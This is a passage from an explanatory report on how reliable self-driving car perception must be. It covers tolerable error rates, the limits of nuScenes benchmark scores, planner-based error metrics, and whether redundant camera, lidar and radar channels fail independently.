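In other studies, self-driving systems seem to tolerate far more error. *Suraksha* (Zhao, Hari and colleagues, 2021) degraded the perception of an industrial self-driving system in a set of driving situations. The system tolerated up to 10 percent noise and delay, even in the harder situations. It could also process camera images less often. A later paper, *Zhuyi* (2022), notes that ten frames a second were enough in the situations studied with one camera.

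*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021) explains how simulation can find such a tolerance. At each time step, the engineer adds an error to the true description of the road and gives the result to the planner. The planner acts on it, and the simulator updates the scene. If the car never comes within a set distance of another object, that sequence of errors was safe. Repeating the test with many errors shows roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe errors lies. Singh and colleagues expect the boundary to differ by place. On a highway, perception needs both high recall and high precision, but in a pedestrian zone high recall could be enough, presumably because unnecessary braking does less harm there.

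A tolerance of 10 percent refers to the size of the errors, while 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is how often an error may be large enough to cause a severe collision. The planner will still brake for a stopped car that perception places at 55 metres when it is really at 50, but not for one that perception omits. A system can therefore cope with small errors in every frame and still need severe misses to be extremely rare. A limited set of simulated situations is unlikely to include an error that happens once in 200,000 hours.

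The 2022 model by Popov and colleagues also looks lenient. In it, hazards appear at the rate measured on German motorways, and the perception system initially misses a small share of them. A missed hazard can disappear, cause an accident or be detected late, and a late detection can still end in an accident. The chance of a severe accident over 9,100 hours is almost 2 percent if the system initially misses one hazard in 10,000, and 8 percent if it misses one in 2,000.

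Popov and colleagues consider even the 2 percent figure only modestly safe and worse than human accident rates. But an 8 percent chance over 9,100 hours is about one severe accident in 110,000 hours, close to Oboril and colleagues' figure for human drivers on German motorways. At that accident rate, perception would overlook a hazard about every ten hours, whereas Oboril and colleagues would allow only one severe miss in 26,000 hours for a car to be as safe as a human driver.

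Popov and colleagues count every hazard that perception overlooks at first, even if the car detects it a second later, and assume that only one or two in 10,000 of these late detections end in an accident. They had no suitable data for this probability, so they tried a range of values, and the low accident rates they report depend on those values. Oboril and colleagues instead count only misses severe enough to injure someone badly, and expect one in five to cause a collision.

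In the 2022 model, how long perception overlooked a hazard made no visible difference to safety, though in the earlier braking example an extra half-second nearly doubled the impact speed. This odd result comes from the same simplification, since Popov and colleagues gave each overlooked hazard a fixed chance of ending in an accident, however long it went unnoticed.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, extended the model to roads with intersections. Using recordings of human drivers at up to 80 km/h, they separated driving through intersections from driving between them, and speeds above 15 metres per second (54 km/h) from lower ones. They assumed that perception was equally likely to miss a hazard in each setting. Above 54 km/h, perception failures caused more accidents between intersections than inside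 them, while at lower speeds they caused more inside. The researchers recommend improving perception first for fast driving between intersections.

Differences in how often each situation occurs probably explain much of this ranking. In the recordings, drivers went from fast driving to braking 2,870 times between intersections while staying above 54 km/h, but only twice inside intersections. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, which leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. It treats every accident below 54 km/h as minor, but a car at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian. The ranking therefore doesn't show that misses at city intersections matter less.

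The motorway figures do not contradict the 2025 result, even though dangerous situations are most common in the slowest of their three speed ranges. That range starts at 80 km/h, so all of it would count as fast in the intersection model.

Popov and colleagues also found that accidents depend heavily on how well the car responds to hazards it has detected. In the 2022 model, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours rose above 80 percent when the car responded wrongly to one in a million correctly perceived hazards. Correctly perceived hazards vastly outnumber overlooked ones, so even a tiny failure rate among them can make an accident likely. A limit on perception errors is therefore useful only if the planner is also extremely reliable.

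### Is "as safe as a human" the right target?

All these limits depend on how safe the car has to be. Oboril and colleagues quote a German government commission that considered licensing automated cars justifiable only if they promised to do at least somewhat less harm than human drivers. Many engineers aim much higher. At a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Thakur (2023) contrasted three goals: about 75 times better than a human for ASIL D, the strictest class in the car industry's main safety standard; three to ten times better for Tesla; and no failures at all for the public. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and argue that sensors that fail independently could achieve it.

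A safety target ten times stricter cuts the tolerable error rate to a tenth. Under the model of Oboril and colleagues, a car 100 times safer than human drivers on German motorways could make at most one severe miss in 2.6 million hours.

The limit for a single component can be much looser. As an example, Topan and colleagues suggest that a driverless car's cameras could be allowed one error relevant to a lane change every 10,000 hours. That is 20 times the overall rate of severe misses that Oboril and colleagues would allow for an MTBF of 10⁶ hours. The two figures are compatible because another sensor may catch a camera error, and many errors relevant to a lane change would not cause a severe collision.

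The case for accepting human-level safety, or slightly better, is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. If a car is even 20 percent safer than the drivers it would replace, people will die in crashes it could have prevented during each year spent making it ten times safer. The driverless fleets of 2026 also report far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, so matching the average driver may no longer be a demanding test for them.

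One objection is that the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person who switched to a car of average safety would take on more risk. Topan and colleagues put the human rate at one death every 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, depending on the region, and note that developers often aim for a rate about ten times lower, partly to allow for impaired drivers.

A car that is safer on average can also be more dangerous to particular people. Topan and colleagues cite Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Regulators might reasonably refuse to allow such a car because it would put road workers at greater risk while making everyone else safer.

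The same problem arises with weather. Suppose a car meets the limit of one severe miss in 200,000 hours, but all its misses happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1 percent of its driving. In heavy rain it would have a severe miss every 2,000 hours and, if one in five still caused a collision, a severe crash every 10,000 hours. That is about 13 times the human average on German motorways, although the car's overall record would be nearly eight times better than that average. A limit on perception errors therefore has to hold separately in each kind of condition the car is allowed to drive in.

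## How accurate is the best perception, and what do benchmark scores leave out?

To be as safe as human drivers on German motorways, a driverless car can make only about one severe miss in 26,000 hours. Researchers test detectors on public recordings, most often the nuScenes collection. The benchmark score they report is a percentage that combines many kinds of error, not a rate of severe misses per hour.

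### How nuScenes scores a detector

nuScenes contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The recording car carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Annotators drew boxes around objects of ten classes, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, in two frames of every second. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, set out the scoring rules.

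A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object, as seen from above. The benchmark applies four distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. If a detector places a pedestrian 1.5 metres from her true position, the box is correct under the two looser limits, but under the two stricter ones it counts as both a miss and a false detection. The looser limits can therefore accept a box that puts an object in the wrong lane.

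For each class and each limit, the benchmark then computes average precision. It summarises a detector's precision and recall over the whole range of confidence settings:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth confidence setting. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the four limits and the ten classes.

The benchmark's combined score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), gives half its weight to mAP. The other half depends on how accurately the detector measures the objects it finds:

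NDS = (5 mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))) / 10

The sum covers five average errors e, in position (metres), size, orientation (radians), speed (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. The detector MV2DFusion, for example, has an mAP of 74.5 percent and errors of 0.245, 0.229, 0.269, 0.199 and 0.115. Its NDS is therefore (3.725 + 3.943) / 10, or 76.7 percent. Errors above 1 count as 1, so an average speed error of 10 metres per second lowers the score as much as an error of 1 metre per second.

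The benchmark counts vehicles only within 50 metres, pedestrians and cyclists within 40, and cones and barriers within 30. Those ranges suit city streets, but a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 77 metres to stop, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The score therefore does not cover the distances that matter most on a highway. The benchmark also leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a detector loses no points for missing a person who appears clearly on camera but not in the lidar or radar data.

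### The best scores in 2026

Detectors that use only cameras remain well behind those that add lidar. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports 60.9 percent mAP and 66.5 percent NDS for a camera-only detector on the 150 validation scenes, the best in its comparison. Pretraining on three-dimensional geometry seems to account for much of the recent progress. An older detector reached 49.9 percent mAP with a general-purpose image model of the same size, while the models with geometric training all exceeded 56 percent. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports 57.1 percent mAP and 64.1 percent NDS for another camera-only detector on the 150 test scenes, whose annotations the organisers keep private.

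*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that use cameras and lidar together. The highest scores on the test scenes, 77.9 percent mAP and 78.8 percent NDS, belong to a version of MV2DFusion that combines several models and runs them on altered copies of the input, which is probably too slow for a moving car. Among single models, MambaFusion has the highest mAP, 74.7 percent. The paper also reports the highest NDS for it, 77.2 percent, but the errors listed give only 76.3 percent in the NDS formula, slightly less than the single-model version of MV2DFusion. BEVFusion, a widely used detector from 2023, scores 70.2 percent mAP in the same table, so three years of work on single models have added less than five points.

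Detectors that combine lidar and cameras outperform camera-only detectors mostly because of the lidar. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports an NDS of 71.4 percent for its detector with lidar alone and 74.0 percent with lidar and cameras.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. On KITTI, an older and smaller collection, the entries in 16th to 20th place score about 96 percent on the measure that sets the ranking, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. On Argoverse 2, a newer collection from several US cities, Kaul and colleagues measured BEVFusion's recall at a single confidence setting, with a matching limit of two metres. Recall was 56 percent for cars and 30 percent for trucks, compared with 60 and 43 percent on nuScenes.

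Benchmark scores pool every condition in the recordings, so a detector can do badly at night, in rain or in fog without lowering its score much. If 2 percent of the objects in the test scenes appear in heavy rain and a detector misses all of them, its overall recall falls by at most two points, roughly the margin between leading models. *Foundation4D*, for instance, leads the next-best model in its comparison by 1.7 points of mAP.

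Benchmark scores can leave out rare objects entirely. As Deniz and Koçyiğit point out, a detector that learns ten classes cannot report objects outside them, such as debris on the road. The nuScenes class list excludes police vehicles, so the benchmark counts a correctly drawn box around one as a false positive.

Deniz and Koçyiğit tested a more flexible method, in which an image model searches camera images for whatever a text prompt names, such as "car" or "ambulance", and simple rules turn the result into a box. The image model found and correctly named 84 percent of the objects within range, but the method reached only 29.8 percent mAP with boxes fitted to lidar points. When the researchers used the prompt "person", the model also marked people on advertising billboards, so they switched to "pedestrian".

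None of these scores measures a system in use on the road. The companies that run driverless taxis do not publicly score their perception software on these benchmarks, and their cars carry different sensors from the nuScenes car. The self-driving company QCraft has published NDS figures of 69 to 74 percent for three of its detectors, but it measured them on its own private recordings. Companies' systems may be much better than the public models, but the leaderboards can't show by how much.

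### Why a score does not give an error rate

To compare a detector with the limit of one severe miss in 26,000 hours, an engineer would need to convert its mAP into dangerous errors per hour. No formula can do this, because mAP discards most of the information needed.

The score weights all objects of a class equally, whether or not they are in the car's path. It also weights all classes equally, so a detector that missed every pedestrian could still score 90 percent mAP if it detected the other nine classes perfectly.

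Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, but a car has to use one. Kaul and colleagues ran three detectors at the same threshold on the nuScenes validation scenes. BEVFusion detected 3,440 phantom cars, about a tenth as many as the lidar-only detectors AB3DMOT (36,239) and CenterPoint (40,172). But it missed 3,865 real cars, more than AB3DMOT (3,252) or CenterPoint (3,554). BEVFusion's mAP is clearly higher than CenterPoint's. Lowering its confidence threshold would have given it fewer misses and more phantoms without changing its mAP.

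The benchmark scores each frame separately, so it cannot distinguish brief misses from long ones. Suppose a detector has 90 percent recall and runs at ten frames a second. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian for a whole second is one in ten billion. If a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next 90 percent of the time, recall can still be 90 percent, but the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 26. If dark clothing makes the detector miss one pedestrian in ten throughout the car's approach, and it always detects the other nine, recall is again 90 percent and the chance is one in ten.

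A detector can miss an object for many seconds. In one nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed the vehicle directly ahead in 38 annotated frames, or about 19 of the scene's 20 seconds. Its recall for cars is 60 percent, so if misses were independent, the probability of 38 in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁵. A single cause must have persisted, which may have been a steady error in position, since a box more than two metres off also counts as a miss.

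The recordings are also far too short. nuScenes contains 5.6 hours of driving in total, including 50 minutes each in the validation and test sets. If a detector made no severe misses in 50 minutes, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it makes fewer than one every 17 minutes. Establishing a rate below one in 26,000 hours would take about 78,000 hours without a severe miss. A condition that arises once in 1,000 hours would probably not appear in the recordings.

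### Measuring the effect on a planner

Most perception errors are harmless, and a longer dataset would not solve this problem for benchmarks. Several researchers have therefore tried to score an error by how it affects the car's driving.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go. The network takes a map and the objects of the past two seconds. It divides the area around the car into squares 0.3 metres wide and gives the probability that the car will be in each square, at 16 moments over the next four seconds. Philion and colleagues run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and measure how far the two predictions differ. They call the result the planning KL-divergence (PKL):

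PKL = Σₜ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Pₜ is the prediction for moment t given the true objects, Qₜ is the prediction given the detected ones, and x runs over the squares. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the planner can only stop or drive on. Given the true objects, which include a stopped car ahead, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to driving on. If the detector misses the stopped car and the probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car in a nearby car park, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is zero.

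When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS hardly depended on which five they chose, while PKL scores were worse when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. They also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in each of 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. Participants agreed with PKL's ranking in 79 percent of 730 answers. Comments suggest that some participants misunderstood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

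PKL assumes that the planner drives sensibly and that other road users do not react to the car over the next four seconds. Philion and colleagues used a rough planner. The position to which it gave the highest probability was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. PKL also registers any change of plan, whether or not the new plan is dangerous.

Ranking two detectors by PKL instead of average precision can reverse their order. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared the detector REG, with an average precision of 0.45, and FCOS3D, a camera-only detector with 0.32. FCOS3D had a much better median PKL, about 1 compared with 23 for REG (lower is better). The researchers say this is because PKL also depends on how well a detector measures size, orientation and speed. Their test used only ten scenes, or 200 seconds of driving.

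The same experiment shows why a better PKL doesn't always mean safer driving. REG had detected a bus near the car, but with too little confidence to report it. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi made REG report every object that would be dangerous if real, it reported the bus, and the planned path in that scene became safer. Across all ten scenes, however, the additional false detections worsened the median PKL from 23 to 27.

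### Measuring the cost of a wrong decision

The size of a change in a car's plan is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A long detour around a phantom cone loses a little time, while a slight swerve into a real cone causes a collision. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore measure the change in the calculation behind the planner's decision. Their method needs a planner with a utility function, which gives each possible action a value in each possible situation. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

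Let a* be the best action when perception is perfect, and a any alternative. The planner's preference for a* is

ξ = EU(a*) − EU(a)

where EU is the expected utility. A perception error can change this preference. Li and Yang calculate the change for every alternative and take the largest reduction as the score for the error.

In an example from the paper, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road, and a cone stands two to three metres to the left of the car's centre line. The planner assigns driving on a penalty of 10 if the cone is within a metre of that line and no penalty otherwise. Braking to a stop has a penalty of 5 wherever the cone is. With correct perception, the planner prefers driving on by 5. If perception places the cone between the centre line and one metre to its left, the planner prefers stopping by 5. The error has changed the preference by 10 and reversed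 the decision. Placing the cone between one and two metres to the left would be as large an error as many serious ones, but it would not change the preference. Li and Yang call the part of an error that affects the preference planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

The score for a missed obstacle can depend on how the car brakes. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) failed to detect a stationary obstacle. PKL gave a worse score the closer the obstacle was. For a planner that needed about 30 metres to stop, the utility-based measure gave its worst score to a miss at 30 metres, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even with timely braking. That ranking comes from a utility function that puts more weight on avoiding a collision than on making it less severe. At 20 metres, timely braking would still have cut the impact speed from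 50 to about 32 km/h, which could save a pedestrian's life.

Li and Yang, who worked at QCraft, used the utility-based measure to follow one of the company's detectors through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, but PKL and the utility-based measure hardly improved after the seventh round, and the final version was not among the best by either. The later rounds had raised NDS without improving the planner's decisions. In a separate test, ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios on which the measures disagreed. They sided with the utility-based measure over NDS in 82 percent of cases and over PKL in 61 percent.

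Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners are not comparable, and that engineers must verify the planner before using it to judge perception. A poor planner could make a dangerous detector look harmless, for instance by braking so often that a missed object doesn't change how the car drives.

### Measures that need no planner

Other measures estimate an object's importance from its position and movement alone. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate three scores for each object, based on its distance from the car, how close it will come if both keep their current velocity, and how soon that will happen. Each score is 1 − (x/Z)², where x is the distance or time and Z is a limit beyond which the score is zero. The object's criticality combines them:

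κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for closest approach and 8 seconds for time. A vehicle 15 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds scores 0.75 on each, which gives it a criticality of 0.98. A vehicle 25 metres away and receding has a criticality of 0.31. Missing the first vehicle lowers the weighted recall about three times as much as missing the second.

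Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by how well they found cars, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the standard one in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 with a distance of 4 metres. The detector with the highest average precision lost first place in some combinations. However, seven of the nine detectors were variants of one lidar design, so some changes of rank may reflect small differences. The rankings also changed with the limits, and the method doesn't show which limits best predict crashes. It doesn't assume a particular planner, but it assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction.

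*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the likely severity of a collision. For pedestrians, it uses a statistical model of real accidents in which the probability of death at 50 km/h is about 5 percent for a 40-year-old and 29 percent for an 80-year-old. The worst missed object in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so even many easy detections cannot compensate for it. The measure also includes lane detection. A missed car in the next lane counts less if the system has located its own lane correctly, and more if the system mistakenly places its own lane where that car is. This assumes that the planner follows whichever lane the perception system reports.

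The effort metrics of Kaul and colleagues, which classed most perception errors as not critical, instead assume a car that avoids collisions by braking in a straight line after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a phantom, the braking required in each frame is

a = Δv² / 2(R − 0.3Δv)

where Δv is the speed at which the car approaches the phantom and R is the distance to it. A car at 8 metres per second with a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead would brake at 1.4 metres per second squared. Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the false speed reduction, which is critical from 2.5 metres per second. For a missed object, a similar calculation allows for the object's own acceleration. The score is the hardest braking needed at any moment of the miss, which is critical from 4 metres per second squared.

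A phantom that calls for mild braking over a long period can produce a larger false speed reduction than one that calls for hard braking briefly. In one scene, mild braking over 24 frames added up to 17.5 metres per second, nearly twice the total for hard braking over three frames. The figure does not predict how much a real car would slow down. The worst phantom scored 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h, because the recorded car never braked for it and the demand kept adding up.

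The hardest assumption to justify is which objects could collide with the car. In their main analysis, Kaul and colleagues included every object that might reach the car within five seconds if either vehicle braked, accelerated or swerved. Across three detectors and 50 minutes of nuScenes driving, this gave 2,946 critical misses, or about 1,200 per detector per hour. The total fell to 47, or about 19 per detector per hour, under a stricter test that predicts a single path for each vehicle from its current motion. The stricter test can overlook collisions caused by later manoeuvres, while the looser one includes cars on the other side of the road. The true number of dangerous misses could lie between the two totals or below both, since neither test accounts for lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find errors worth examining, but say the metrics cannot certify a car as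 safe.

### Simulating errors and searching for harmful ones

Unlike recorded driving, a simulator can show what a car does after its own mistake, but producing realistic camera and lidar data for every simulated scene is slow. Many researchers therefore replace the sensors and the detector with a perception error model, which takes the true objects in the simulation and returns the objects a detector might report.

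To build a model of a detector's errors, engineers run the detector on a recorded dataset and match its output to the annotations. They then train a small model to predict, from an object's true state, how likely the detector is to find it and how far off the box will be. In the simulator, this model draws random errors with those probabilities and passes the resulting detections to the planner. The method requires no assumptions about the planner, but it can only reproduce what happened in the recordings. A model based on nuScenes is limited to that dataset's few hours of driving. If the model draws errors separately for each frame, it will match the detector's recall but produce far too few misses that last many frames.

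In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues built a model of BEVFusion's perception errors. They used it to tune two planners in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, until 100 random samples of errors in each of five driving tasks caused no collision. Then they searched for errors that would cause a collision while keeping the benchmark score as high as possible.

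The search began by hiding each vehicle completely to find which ones the car would then hit. For each of those, it found a shorter gap in detection that still led to a collision. It then made small random changes, restoring some missed detections and shifting boxes slightly, and kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390, combined with position errors averaging six centimetres, was enough to cause a collision. This sequence had an NDS of 98 percent. Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99 percent of BEVFusion's real results. Following another car in a lane was harder to disrupt, and the best-scoring harmful sequence had 148 misses and an NDS of 81 percent. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a version of the score that penalises the longest unbroken miss, but the search found sequences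 with fewer misses and larger position errors that still caused collisions.

Small random changes to a harmful sequence usually prevented the collision but barely affected the score. Two sets of errors with nearly the same score can therefore lead to very different driving. The results cover only these two planners, and the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car. A planner that left wider margins might have avoided some of the collisions.

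It is unknown how often such sequences would occur on the road. Under the error model, they were fairly typical of BEVFusion, but each caused a collision only when the errors fell within a narrow range, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all such ranges. The tuning runs set only a loose upper limit. By the same statistical rule that applies to hours of driving, 100 samples without a collision show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of samples in that task would cause one.

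## Do extra sensors make dangerous errors rare enough?

A detector that makes too many mistakes to guide a car alone may still be useful as one of several. If either the camera or the lidar is enough to detect an object, the car misses it only when both fail at once, which seldom happens if their failures are rare and independent. How much safer this makes the car depends on how it combines its sensors and how often a single cause makes them fail together.

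### One fused model or separate channels

A fused model is a single neural network that takes in camera images, lidar points and sometimes radar returns, and produces one list of objects. During training it learns how much weight to give each sensor. Its advantage is that it can combine weak evidence. Five lidar points and a dark smudge in the image may each be too little evidence to report an object, but together they may be enough to identify a pedestrian.

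In a car with separate channels, each sensor type has its own detector and list of objects. A fixed rule then combines the lists. The rule might be to brake if either list contains an obstacle ahead. The camera channel might discard the smudge and the lidar channel might discard the five points, so the car could miss a pedestrian whom a fused model would find. But a fault in one sensor can't corrupt the other's list.

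Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues for separate channels because a model designed to rely on all its sensors is unlikely to interpret the road properly if it loses one of them, for example when mud covers the front camera. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes the mechanism in a fused network, which works out each object's box from a mixture of camera and lidar features. When fog or low sun spoils the image, the spoiled features stay in the mixture and can interfere with lidar data that is still correct.

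Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that engineers have to test a fused model as a whole but may be able to test separate channels one at a time. Some cars combine the two designs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that his company's software processes each sensor's data separately before fusing the results (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026).

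### Multiplying small probabilities

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out the best-known argument for separate channels in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their target is at most 10⁻⁹ safety-critical perception errors per hour. Without further assumptions, a company would have to record more than 10⁹ hours of driving to show it had met this target. They equate this with recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

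They propose three subsystems, each based on a different technology. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the majority wins, so the car misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. The subsystems don't have to be perfectly independent. For any two of them, with errors A and B, the argument requires only that

P(A and B) ≤ c · P(A) · P(B)

where c is a constant that would be 1 for independent errors. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p per hour, each of the three pairs misses it together with probability at most cp², so the car's total is at most 3cp². The same holds for phantoms, which brings the limit for both kinds of error to 6cp². With c = 1, the car meets the target if p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss and one phantom per subsystem in roughly 77,000 hours. Engineers can test for that with data on the order of 10⁵ hours instead of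 10⁹, and they can rerun the same recordings after each software update.

The third subsystem matters because two cannot reduce both missed obstacles and phantoms, which are detections of obstacles that aren't there. Suppose each subsystem has one dangerous miss and one dangerous phantom in 100,000 hours. If the car brakes whenever either of two subsystems reports an obstacle, the chance of a miss falls to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the chance of a phantom doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If it brakes only when both agree, the chance of a phantom falls to 10⁻¹⁰, but the chance of a miss doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With a majority vote among three subsystems, both chances are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

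Weast, who was responsible for automated-vehicle standards at Mobileye, uses two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. He puts the human rate at one injury crash in 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each channel were no better than that, both would fail together with probability (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is 50,000 times lower than the human rate.

To get his figure, Weast assumes that the channels fail independently and that each could drive the car safely alone. He also assumes that every sensing failure causes a crash, which is too pessimistic. Phantoms, he assumes, cause no crashes as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but they often don't. Squaring an hourly rate also counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, although most would last only seconds. The other simplifications matter much less than the assumption of independence.

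Mobileye makes the same argument for its own cars, which also have one subsystem that uses cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. It says the probability that a car misses a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, so it can validate each subsystem against a much lower mean time between failures (MTBF).

### Shared causes

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If 1 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. If that share stays the same, making each channel ten times more reliable would cut joint failures only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent failures.

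Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' failures, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Unless ρ is about as small as p, the first term dominates and the benefit of squaring disappears. The constant c in the 2017 argument allows for some dependence, but in this example it would have to be 1,000. With three subsystems at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 percent of failures shared between each pair, the limit on the car's error rate rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 800 times the target.

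Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that their errors are nearly independent. Bad weather affects cameras, while radar still works in it but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers argue that they tend to cause different errors. The camera will tend to miss objects, while the lidar will tend to detect objects that aren't there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. These false detections would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

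Fog or ice can make the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian. Radar may still detect her, but a system that uses a majority vote would reject that detection because the other two sensors missed her.

Besides weather, the fault taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues covers hardware, calibration, software and combinations of faults. Calibration faults are a problem for fusion because it depends on knowing exactly where each sensor points, and vibration and heat can shift that alignment. An error of one degree moves an object 60 metres away by about a metre, enough to put it in the wrong lane. A fused model may then match lidar points to the wrong part of the image, and separate channels may disagree about which lane a car is in. Possenti and colleagues cite studies of temperature-related calibration drift in both lidar and radar, so heat could affect two channels at once.

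Timing errors have a similar effect. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres between measurements that its software treats as simultaneous. The software inside a sensor can also be faulty. For example, a fault in the processing that turns a camera's raw signal into an image gives the detector a corrupted image even when the lens and the light are fine.

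Possenti and colleagues also note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the car keeps driving normally with less protection than its designers intended. If a hidden fault disables one channel for 1 percent of driving time, the other channel has no backup during that time. If that other channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of a joint failure in any given hour is again about 10⁻⁷. It is unclear how common such faults are, because most public recordings of difficult conditions concentrate on weather. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 software routines that add faults to recorded data. Engineers can use these to test detectors, but not to learn how often the faults occur.

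The software that processes the sensors' combined output can also fail, as it did in the Tempe crash, and adding more sensors doesn't protect against that.

### How often errors coincide

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks make independent mistakes. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Giving the networks different architectures barely changed the correlation.

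Five networks, each about 91 percent accurate on letters, were all wrong on about 4 percent of images. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six images in a million. Penalising pairs of networks for making the same mistake brought the correlation between their errors below 0.3 only at a setting that reduced their average accuracy from 91 to about 72 percent.

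Different views of the same object helped more. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. This setup is closer to a car with several sensors, but the views were still the same kind of data, and the task was much simpler than detecting pedestrians.

A company can't easily prove that its channels are independent enough. It would have to show that joint failures happen less than once in 10⁹ hours, which takes about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar figure by calculating how much data it takes to measure a sufficiently small correlation. Redundancy therefore removes the need for an infeasible test only if engineers have another good reason to believe the channels are independent.

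Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide evidence from real car sensors. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes validation scenes, and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of objects that both would miss if their errors were independent:

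| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

At every distance, the lidar and camera detectors both miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Adding the camera detector still helps. Within 10 metres, it cuts the share of objects missed from 15.6 percent with lidar alone to 5.2 percent. This is a threefold reduction, but it would have been more than fivefold if the errors were independent.

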